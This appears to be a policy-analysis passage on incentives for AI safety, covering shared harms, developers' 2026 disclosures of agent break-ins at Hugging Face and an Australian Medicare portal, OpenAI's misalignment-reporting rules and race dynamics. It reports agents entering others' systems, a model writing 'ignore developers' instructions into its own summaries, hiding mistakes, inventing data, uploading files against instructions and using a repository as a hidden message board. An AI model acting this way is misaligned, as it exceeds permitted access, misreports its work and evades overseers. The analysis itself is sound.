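Safety lasts longer in simulations where users learn from their own experience and sometimes try a different strategy at random, because at any time a few of them are checking. When users experimented a lot, 56 percent of developers remained safe even at a checking cost of 2.

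Users can save effort without giving up all protection. One strategy in the model is to check until the product has been safe three times in a row, then check only a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, this requires less than half as much checking as checking every round. The strategy works well partly because each developer in the model is either always safe or always unsafe. A real developer could behave well until it had earned people's trust and then cut its spending on safety.

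A penalty larger than the cost of safety would remove the temptation to skimp on it, even if nobody checked. This is harder in practice than in the model, where the penalty applies whenever somebody uses an unsafe product. A real regulator has to discover the problem first, and often relies on users, journalists or researchers to do so.

Neither model helps much with shared harms. Bashir and colleagues give an unsafe product a fraction $\mu$ of the value that a safe one has for its user. If the product damages only a shared resource, the user still gets nearly the full benefit, so $\mu$ is close to 1. A user who checks then has little selfish reason to leave, and the unsafe product can remain popular as long as the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. The media model has the same gap because it assumes that unsafe products hurt the people who adopt them. News about a shared harm would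 have to prompt action from people who had lost little themselves, or from officials who could act for them.

### When users can't judge safety

Another assumption in the models is that a user who checks finds out the truth. Wan's case shows how badly that assumption can fail. Her parents allege that ChatGPT planned how she would come off her epilepsy medication and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February 2026. The New York Times found that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times and that ChatGPT reassured her in some exchanges, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. No court has ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI says the model involved is no longer available.

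Wan was not a careless user. She doubted the product's advice and kept asking for reassurance, but she asked the product itself. To check the advice reliably, she would have had to ask her neurologist, who told the Times that he would not have considered taking her off the drug.

Economists call something a *credence good* if buyers can't easily judge its quality even after using it, as with a car repair or a medical treatment. Much of what chatbots provide is like this. A user soon knows whether a recipe worked, but bad medical or tax advice can look fine for months. Children are probably even less able to judge. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026, want OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until someone independently verifies its safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).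 An independent check would spare each family from making its own.

Users may never notice some harms. The state complaints against OpenAI allege damage to critical thinking, and a person whose reasoning slowly gets worse will have trouble noticing it. This harms users, but it gives the developer almost as little reason to be careful as damage to a shared resource does, because nobody can say when it began or how severe it was.

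### Volunteers' time and reporting channels

curl is a free program for transferring data that runs inside billions of devices. A small group maintains it, and from 2019 the project paid people who reported security flaws. At the end of January 2026 it stopped paying. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, blamed a flood of worthless reports, many of them written with AI by people hoping for a reward. More than 15 percent of reports had once described a real vulnerability, but by 2025 the share had fallen below 5 percent. The maintainers therefore went from reading about seven reports for each real flaw to reading more than twenty.

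The damaged resource is the maintainers' attention. Every false report leaves them less time for real ones, and almost none of that harm falls on the sender. Ending the payments gave people less reason to send junk, but it also took away honest researchers' reward. If those researchers now search curl for flaws less often, everyone who relies on it will be slightly less safe, including AI developers who use it in their systems.

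A maintainer who receives a bad report can see who sent it but usually can't tell which company's model wrote it. Nobody's share of the damage is large enough to justify a lawsuit, even if the law allowed one. Maintainers can quit, but that would make the damage worse. The model's developer also loses few customers, because users who want a convincing report get what they asked for.

A developer could train its model to test a suspected flaw before calling it real. That would use more computing power and disappoint some users, while mostly benefiting strangers. AI can also help maintainers. In 2025 Stenberg credited a researcher's AI-assisted findings with leading to dozens of fixes in curl. AI tools can produce useful reports when a competent person checks the results, so a blanket ban on AI-written reports would exclude some of the best ones.

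In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an agent in a test had pressured a real open-source maintainer. The maintainer was an identifiable victim, but is unlikely to sue over an unwanted argument with a machine. The harm becomes serious if many agents do the same thing, because maintainers may grow suspicious of every newcomer, and projects that depend on volunteers could lose some future contributors.

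In that case, somebody was at least watching the agent. A maintainer who encountered an agent outside a test might not realise it was a machine, let alone know which developer to complain to.

Channels for reporting AI failures are vulnerable in the same way. A few thousand plausible but false submissions could take up most of the time of the AI Incident Database's two editors, and a developer whose model wrote them would bear almost none of the harm. The editors could require people to register before submitting, but some honest reporters with reason to fear for their jobs might then not report.

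### Public trust

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that misuse, malfunctions and wider disruption can erode trust and discourage people from adopting AI. A harm to one company's users can thus become a shared harm. After the Character.AI cases, at least one online safety nonprofit advised against companion-like chatbots for everyone under 18, regardless of how careful the company was.

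Usage figures show little sign of a collapse in trust so far. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In a Pew Research Center study from December 2025, more than a year after Garcia's lawsuit, nearly a third of American teenagers said they used chatbots daily. But people often keep using things they distrust, especially when their school or employer expects it. Trust may also fall slowly for years and then matter suddenly, for example when a legislature votes on a ban.

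Nobody can tell how much any one developer's decision contributed to a fall in trust, so each developer can treat its own share as negligible even while the industry as a whole is doing itself real harm.

### Why slow damage seldom becomes a record

Official definitions of an AI incident suit sudden harms to particular people better than gradual damage. The OECD's definition covers an event, circumstance or series of events in which AI directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of certain rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The EU AI Act's narrower category of "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged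 harms and near harms to people, property or the environment, and contributors need only argue plausibly that harm occurred.

The table applies the three definitions to some of the cases above. The entries are judgements, since none of these bodies has published a ruling on all of these cases.

| Harm | OECD | EU AI Act | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot | Yes, if the chatbot contributed | Yes, if the chatbot contributed | Yes, as an alleged harm |
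| An agent pressures a maintainer | Perhaps | Probably not | Probably |
| Junk reports exhaust a project's volunteers | Perhaps, as harm to a community | Probably not | Perhaps, once somebody writes about it |
| The public gradually loses trust in AI | Hard to fit | No | Hard to fit |

A company doesn't always have to report a serious incident, because the Act's duties also depend on the type of system. The OECD's wording leaves the most room for harms to shared resources, since "communities" could include a group of volunteers and "series of events" could include a year of junk reports. But the OECD's monitor starts from news stories. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which analyses the monitor's records up to August 2026, describes harms to rights, physical safety and economic assets. None of these categories clearly covers wasted attention or lost trust.

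Another obstacle is that the AI Incident Database records dated events. No single false report to curl was worth recording, and thousands of them had no common date. A warning on the day the payments stopped, the obvious date to use, would have come too late to help the maintainers, who had already spent many hours on worthless reports.

Richards and colleagues point out that journalists also prefer surprising and controversial stories. Harms that nobody has yet described are likely to go unrecorded. Their own study illustrates the difficulty, since it sorts the victims in the database into eight groups, such as users, employees, organisations and the public, and only one group, nature, is a shared resource. That group covers cases such as an AI monitor that missed poachers hunting rhinos.

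Bengio and colleagues classify some diffuse harms as "systemic risks", a category that includes effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and act for themselves. They describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. Evidence is limited even for some harms with clear victims. AI-generated scams are well documented, but they found little systematic data on how common or severe these scams are.

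Slow damage is easier to see in a rate than in a list of incidents. Outsiders know how badly curl's reports deteriorated because Stenberg published the share that turned out to be real. Other projects could publish the same figure every month, and a steady fall would show up before anybody quit. The figure would not show which models wrote the reports, so developers would not know how much of the problem came from their own models.

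### Bystanders and harms of both kinds

AI harms many people who neither use it nor depend on a damaged shared resource. Richards and colleagues found harm to the public in 39 percent of incidents and harm to users in 35 percent, with some incidents harming both. They define the public as people doing ordinary things they can't opt out of, such as walking down a street or visiting a hospital. These figures reflect what the press covers, so they don't prove that AI harms bystanders more often than users.

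Some bystanders have sued. One lawsuit against OpenAI concerns a man in Greenwich, Connecticut, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. The plaintiffs' lawyers say ChatGPT encouraged him. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University has also sued the company. Bystanders can trace the harm if investigators obtain the user's conversations, but they have no subscription to cancel. In the invented example, the developer would therefore not lose the 20 in sales but would still bear the other 40, which is enough to justify the precaution.

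Anonymous deepfakes are different, because victims often don't know who made them or with which tool. If the chance of tracing the harm were 10 percent instead of 80, the 40 would fall to 5, the same as for the shared resource. In the study by Richards and colleagues, 9.4 percent of incidents had no known developer or deployer, and about 80 percent of those incidents involved deepfakes.

These incidents nevertheless made up 29 percent of those with a recorded response. The responses came from victims, parents, schools and lawmakers. In 2023, after fake nude images of girls circulated at a high school in New Jersey, parents organised meetings and demanded that the school act. The police opened an investigation but recovered no images. Public anger can evidently prompt a response even when there is no obvious culprit, but the result tends to be new laws or school policies rather than a payment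 by whoever built the tool.

Some incidents harm both an individual and a shared resource. One record in the database describes a caller who used a cloned voice to convince a Canadian couple that their son needed money for legal fees. Such scams also make it harder for everyone else to trust a relative's voice on the phone. When one precaution prevents both kinds of harm, a developer that takes it to avoid a lawsuit also protects the shared resource.

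Protecting users can also worsen harm to shared resources. A coding assistant that tells people to report every suspected flaw may make its users slightly safer but send maintainers many false alarms. A developer that considered only feedback from its customers and lawyers might see this as an improvement.

State attorneys general could change these incentives, since they can sue without having suffered a loss. Their October 2026 complaints against OpenAI cite the Hugging Face breach alongside harms to children, and Iowa's includes a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. But Bernard and Hendrix identify misleading claims about safety as the main charge. OpenAI could reduce its exposure to that charge by promising less, without making its agents any safer for the people whose systems they enter.

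## What made developers disclose incidents in 2026?

During 2026 the public learned of a series of cases in which developers' agents, mostly during tests, had reached someone else's systems. Telling the owner helps them repair the system, but other developers can learn from the incident only once somebody publishes it. For six of the main cases, the table gives the date the owner was told and the date the incident was published. A dash marks a date missing from the accounts cited below.

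| Developer and target | Event | Developer learned of it | Developer told the target | Developer's role became public | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Late July | Two of the three by 30 July | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
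| Meta: outside systems | — | By late July | — | 5 August | OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures |
| OpenAI: a German wiki | Spring | Weeks before it became public | — | 4 September | A report by outside researchers |
| Google: three companies | May | End of July | — | 18 September | A Wall Street Journal report |
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | The prime minister's announcement |

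### Hugging Face and Medicare

OpenAI publicly disclosed that its models were behind the Hugging Face breach one day after realising it. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The software developer Simon Willison dates OpenAI's realisation to 20 July in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. After that exchange, Hugging Face could have named OpenAI publicly, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent.

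The Medicare case moved much more slowly. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the portal publishes statistics about it. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI found the breach while searching records of billions of test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours.

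The email came 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI had known about the breach for at least the last 29 of those days. It attributed that part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected to the delay and the use of a public mailbox.

The government then waited another 13 days before telling the public, and the agency hoped to control when the news came out. On 18 September a ministerial staffer read that OpenAI had just set itself deadlines for publishing incidents, and asked whether OpenAI was about to publish this one. The agency's chief information security officer wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. He may have had good reason, since his team was still checking how far the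 agent had got. But a victim that wants time or wants to avoid embarrassment can keep other developers from learning about an incident, just as the company responsible can.

### Disclosure after outsiders found out

Google did not disclose its case to the public until the Wall Street Journal had found and reported it. Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests, had told Google about the break-ins seven weeks earlier, at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google made sure that the three companies knew, but said the events did not require public disclosure because its model had stopped in all three instances and had done no damage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds another of Google's reasons, that its safety checks had worked as intended.

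Those reasons concern how much harm the victims suffered, but not how much other developers could have learned. In one test, the invented company that the model was supposed to attack shared its name with a real one. Anyone who designs such tests could use that warning, whether or not the real company lost anything. And if Google's model behaved as well as Google says, publishing would have embarrassed Google less than it had already embarrassed OpenAI or Anthropic.

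Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters found that OpenAI officials had known about the episode and chosen to say nothing. The company said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI also admitted an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages, only after others had made it public.

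### Disclosure after a search

Anthropic's disclosure is the clearest case of one company's report leading to another's. Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI's statement. But Irregular, a contractor that several competitors also used, had told every affected developer about the problem in late July, so Anthropic could have kept it secret only if Irregular stayed quiet.

Meta's reason for disclosing is harder to identify. It disclosed after OpenAI and Anthropic had, and after Irregular's notice, any of which could have prompted it. According to ETV Bharat, Meta stressed that its model had not escaped a secure test environment or carried out an advanced attack. A company can make this kind of favourable comparison only when a competitor's worse case is already public.

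OpenAI's own search found the Medicare breach, which Services Australia had not noticed. The Hugging Face attack had led two companies to search old records, and both found break-ins that the victims had mostly missed. These searches are the strongest evidence in the sequence that publishing an incident helps other developers, although a company can search its records without publishing the results.

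None of the six cases in the table was an unprompted disclosure, in which a developer finds a break-in through routine checks and announces it without pressure from an outsider, a competitor or an earlier scandal. Developers may have disclosed lesser faults unprompted, since they had long described odd model behaviour in research papers and system cards. A break-in is harder to admit because it has a victim and may be a crime.

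### Did one disclosure make the next one cheaper?

Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company $D$, that being exposed by somebody else costs it $E$, and that the chance of exposure is $q$. A company that considers only these costs will disclose if

$$qE > D.$$

Suppose disclosing an incident would do a company 4 units of harm ($D$), having it exposed would do 10 ($E$), and the chance of exposure is 0.2 ($q$). The expected harm from silence is 2, which is less than $D$, so the company keeps quiet. Then a competitor admits to a similar incident. The company would no longer look uniquely careless, so $D$ falls to 3, and reporters start asking every developer the same question, so $q$ rises to 0.35. The expected harm from silence is now 3.5, which is more than $D$, so the company discloses. Neither change would have been enough alone. Exposure may also do more harm once competitors have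 disclosed, because a company that stayed silent looks worse beside them.

The order of events in July and August fits this account but doesn't show which of the changes mattered. Openness could spread through the industry if Anthropic and Meta disclosed because they expected less embarrassment, but if they disclosed because Irregular and the press were likely to expose them, disclosure would last only as long as outsiders kept looking for incidents.

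Google's silence is evidence against a strong effect. Google knew about its break-ins by the end of July and saw OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclose first, which should have made its own disclosure about as easy as it would ever be, but it still said nothing. Silence had a short-term advantage, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures led Senator Bernie Sanders to demand that those two companies pause development. When Google's case came out, The Irish Times contrasted its silence with OpenAI's and Anthropic's choice to disclose.

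The Australian response may have made future disclosures riskier for developers. The government set up a taskforce partly to examine whether the breach was a crime, and the deputy prime minister called the breach "utterly unacceptable". A cautious lawyer could conclude that notifying a government invites a criminal investigation. But Albanese complained mainly about the delay, so the lawyer could equally conclude that notifying at once is safer.

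Six cases from four companies are too few to establish why developers disclosed incidents, and the companies are not independent examples. Anthropic, Meta and Google all had incidents in tests run by Irregular, and OpenAI accounts for three of the six cases. The Indian Express names a fifth developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, that also reported similar incidents months after they happened. The table also leaves out developers that searched and found nothing, never searched, or found something and hid it. Without knowing how many developers are in each group, nobody can tell what share of incidents developers disclose or whether that share rose after July.

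### OpenAI's rules for reporting misalignment

The day after the Nightingale Collective's report, OpenAI promised rules for deciding what to publish, and on 16 September it issued them in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", because it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report or a system card.

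The rules cover *misalignment*, which OpenAI defines broadly as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment staff work out what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. Their senior leaders then decide what to do next. A published report describes the behaviour, how OpenAI discovered it, any harm it caused and the company's planned response.

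OpenAI sorts the cases into three groups, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe:

| Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs a larger investigation, generally because it is complex and involves outsiders | No fixed timetable |

The deadlines therefore apply to the cases that are easiest to publish. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack would have been in the group without a timetable, and the Medicare breach presumably would too. Leaving such cases without a deadline is defensible, because attackers could learn from an early announcement about a weakness the victim has not yet fixed, and a company needs time to find out what its agents did on somebody else's servers. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation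 ends. But it can delay the details because of security, legal or responsible-disclosure obligations, and it decides when those apply.

Employees who think their managers have wrongly kept an incident quiet can appeal to senior leadership. That may help when a middle manager is too cautious, but it would do little when senior leaders want silence themselves, as they may have over the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* mentions Reuters' finding that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki weeks earlier.

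The definition is also open to interpretation. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that the rules do not require OpenAI to publish every odd output. Somebody therefore has to judge which ones matter. A model that enters a real company's system because it mistakes the company for part of a test might not count as misaligned, since it may have been following its instructions. Google made roughly that argument about its own model. OpenAI could still report such a case as a security incident, but the new deadlines might not apply.

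OpenAI published six incidents along with the rules:

- An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions into its own working summaries, including one to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes, invented missing historical data and hid mismatches between versions of a source.
- A model looked for leaked access keys on a public code-sharing site while searching for earnings figures. When it could not get the figures, it made them up.
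- Models uploaded material to public file-hosting sites, in October 2025 and January 2026, so that they could cite it or run an image search on it. They did not ask the user.
- Models in separate training runs used an internal software repository as a message board to exchange questions and answers.
- Agents working together on a workbook put it on a public hosting site, although they had instructions to use only local files.

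Most of these cases had no obvious outside victim, apart from whoever owned the leaked keys. The earliest was eleven months old. OpenAI had already partly disclosed the fifth case, agents' use of a secret message board, at a security conference in August. Still, nobody outside OpenAI seemed likely to discover most of the cases, and other developers could use the list to check their own logs for similar incidents.

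OpenAI's September list of six cases did not include the Medicare breach, although the company had emailed Services Australia about it six days earlier. The Business Times reports that OpenAI called the six an initial set, not an account of every case it knew about. Leaving out the breach may have been right, since the agency had taken the portal offline only the day before and was still investigating. But readers of the list would not have learned that OpenAI knew of a break-in at a government agency, and would have had a milder picture of what its models had done.

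### Promises and deadlines after September

On 13 October K. Shanmugam, a senior minister in Singapore, said that Singapore and other countries wanted companies to share details of incidents at once. Two days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, promised that the company would immediately alert affected organisations in Singapore once it was confident that an incident had occurred. He gave no deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether the government would set one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*.

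That promise depends on OpenAI being "confident". OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August and spent the next four weeks validating it. By its own standard, it could have kept the Singapore promise throughout those weeks by saying that it was not yet confident. Lehane admitted that the company should have been "a lot faster". He also pointed out a real difficulty, that some governments want a thorough analysis before they hear anything and others want to know immediately. A company could satisfy both with a short warning and a later report, as OpenAI's own rules allow.

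Lehane said that OpenAI supported legislation on reporting and was working with Australia on a formal procedure. OpenAI is still searching for incidents. When it finds one, it lets the affected organisations decide whether to be named, and publishes a general account if they decline. Anonymity should make victims more willing to cooperate, but it also makes the account harder to check, because outsiders can't ask the victim.

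Other developers have made narrower or less specific commitments. Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore in October that includes technical exchanges on incident response. Google has explained why it thought three break-ins did not need publishing, which gives a rough idea of its threshold but sets no deadline. The proposed SAFE exchange would set common deadlines for its members. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and that it is preparing ways to report incidents to the US government.

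Existing law left much of the decision to disclose to the companies. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like the wiki incident. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web found that the incident did not fit cleanly into either category.

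### A contribution or a way to manage reputation?

One reading of the 2026 disclosures is that developers were starting to build a shared record. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that the victims had not noticed and told competitors what to look for. OpenAI released a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis at OpenAI's request. The disclosures also reached a public database, the OECD's news monitor, which lists Anthropic's case as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

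A less generous reading is that the companies were protecting their reputations and trying to influence regulation. OpenAI promised its reporting rules only after outsiders had exposed the wiki. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research there, told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped its rules would inform "shared standards and regulations". A company can easily follow a law modeled on its own procedure, and OpenAI's procedure sets no deadline for the hardest cases.

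OpenAI's terms for the outside review fit either reading. Fortune reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs of trouble. Other developers might learn more from the weeks when OpenAI missed those signs than from the attack itself, and those weeks are also more embarrassing for OpenAI. But the narrow scope helped the reviewers finish within about six weeks, and it covered many of the key events.

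Developers may disclose incidents both to add to a shared record and to protect their reputations. The motive hardly matters to a competitor trying to avoid the same mistake, but it helps predict what a company will do when publishing stops being useful to it. A company that wants to add to the shared record will probably keep reporting after journalists lose interest, and will include incidents that nobody else knows about. If it is managing its reputation, it will probably report quickly when exposure is likely, and slowly or never when it is not.

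The dates so far give mixed support to the second prediction. OpenAI published within a day when Hugging Face already knew, but waited eleven months to publish the oldest of its six incidents and left the Medicare breach for the Australian government to announce. Anthropic is the main exception. It published within nine days even though two of its victims had noticed nothing, but Irregular knew about the incidents, which weakens the exception. The complexity of the incidents could also explain some of the delays, though the one OpenAI took eleven months to publish was a simple file upload.

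Better evidence would come from the companies' internal logs. OpenAI could publish how many cases its employees flag each quarter, how many it discloses, how long each takes and how often senior leaders overrule an employee who wanted to publish. An outside auditor could randomly sample the unpublished cases and judge whether they were as trivial as OpenAI had decided. If the withheld cases were more embarrassing than the published ones, and no more dangerous to describe, the company would have been withholding them to protect its reputation.

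A short legal deadline would provide another test of why companies were slow to disclose incidents. If they sent hurried notices that they later had to correct, they had probably needed the time to check their facts, whereas earlier notices with few corrections would suggest they had hoped nobody would find out. Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and if it includes a deadline, researchers could compare the notices companies send before and after it takes effect.

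## Do shared deployment norms hold when a rival ignores them?

A developer that delays a release for testing can lose customers to less cautious competitors. For this reason, some leading developers have safety rules that commit them to fewer precautions if their competitors take fewer.

Large developers profess three main norms. The first is to publish a *safety framework*, in which a company lists the dangerous abilities it will look for in its models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and explains what it will do if it finds them. Sixteen companies promised to do this at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The second norm is to test each model for those abilities before releasing it, partly with outside experts. The third is to publish the results, usually in a system card.

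### Who keeps to the norms?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a company survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows the overall results and the three areas closest to the norms above. An A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

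| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Testing for risks | Sharing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
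| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The three leaders did better at sharing information than at testing. Publishing a document is easier than delaying a release, so companies may follow the information-sharing norm more closely. But the experts may also have held testing to a stricter standard.

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had no published safety framework. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) were among the sixteen companies that had promised one at Seoul. The Seoul commitments carried no penalty for breaking that promise.

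A published framework may not bind the company that wrote it. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. Experts couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind, apart from its executives, can stop a release. xAI has no procedure that ties its release decisions to whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Few frameworks give their thresholds as numbers, so an outsider would often struggle to prove that a model had crossed one.

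The testing norm has gaps even among the leaders. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do something dangerous. Some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pay their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. OpenAI also disclosed that its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testing ended. A rule about testing before release does little to address this internal use, and several of the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests or training, before any release.

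The grades deserve some caution because the Future of Life Institute had to take companies at their word about practices that nobody outside could check. The information-sharing grade also depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's own survey, which four of the nine did not, and on whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could test its models carefully and still disagree with that call.

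Mistral, one of the four, objected that the index doesn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify. It can't monitor how people use them, so some of the indicators fit it badly. But it also can't recall a model that proves dangerous, which makes testing before release more important for it than for its competitors.

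An earlier study of different promises found a similar spread. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on their public disclosures about commitments they made to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. The average was only 17 percent for protecting the files that contain a trained model, but this probably understates how much companies do, since they have good reasons to keep quiet about security measures.

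### How companies write rivals into their own rules

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous models. The new version lets OpenAI adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before making an adjustment, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

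In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause.

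The main argument for such changes is that one company's restraint achieves little if its competitors show none. This argument is more convincing for some dangers than for others. Suppose ten attackers want a model's help, and eight of them could get it from a competitor's unprotected model. A careful developer's safeguards then stop only two, so loosening them adds less danger than it would have before the competitor's release.

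The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a competitor's agent breaks into somebody's servers, a second developer's agent is no less likely to do the same. The harms add up, so a competitor's carelessness does not justify guarding one's own agents less closely. A clause that applied only to misuse would be easier to defend than one that covered every kind of risk.

A company might also loosen its safeguards just to keep its customers. OpenAI's conditions seem meant to rule this out, since a loss of sales doesn't change the risks. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions are met.

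Even if every company honours its clause, standards can fall far. Suppose that A, B and C have safeguards at levels 8, 7 and 6, and that A and B promise only to stay one level above the least careful company. If C drops to 2, A and B may both drop to 3. As with a weakest-link good, one company's decision has lowered everyone's standards.

One of the index's expert reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute quotes another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complaining that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. This is a harsh reading of OpenAI's clause, which requires the company to judge that the overall danger would not rise much, but a fairer warning about what a company could do if nobody checked its judgement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even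 as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

The clauses do have some merit, though. A company that would never pause alone misleads people by promising to, and governments can see from an honest condition where they need to step in. The clauses could also discourage a competitor from cutting its safeguards, because it would gain less of an advantage if others followed. The same kind of conditional cooperation can keep incident reporting going. It works only if the competitor believes the others will respond and would be worse off when they did.

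### When would two companies slow down?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, once the more capable of two companies passes a safety threshold, a disaster can end both companies' profits. The threshold represents what safety research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a fixed fraction $g$ of the maximum speed at which either company can develop.

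A company *races* if it develops at full speed. It *paces* if it stays level with the threshold. A company's own development at full speed makes its profits grow at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's development at full speed reduces that growth by a smaller amount, $\beta$. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which disasters strike once a company is above the threshold. (If the danger grows with distance from the threshold, the paper replaces $\lambda$ with the constant rate that would make racing equally profitable.)

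The outcome depends on two cutoffs. The last column uses invented yearly rates, with $\alpha$ at 40 percent, $\beta$ at 20 percent and a threshold that rises at half of full speed.

| Danger | Which of the two is stable? | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Only racing | Below 10 percent a year |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 10 to 20 percent a year |
| $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$ | Only pacing | Above 20 percent a year |

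In the model, each company's profits grow by 20 percent a year if both race (40 percent from its own work minus 20 percent lost to its rival) and by 10 percent if both pace. Racing therefore adds 10 percentage points of growth. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 10 percent, the companies prefer to race even if they could sign a binding agreement to pace. They would race at a 9 percent chance, which would alarm everyone else, because they count only their own lost profits.

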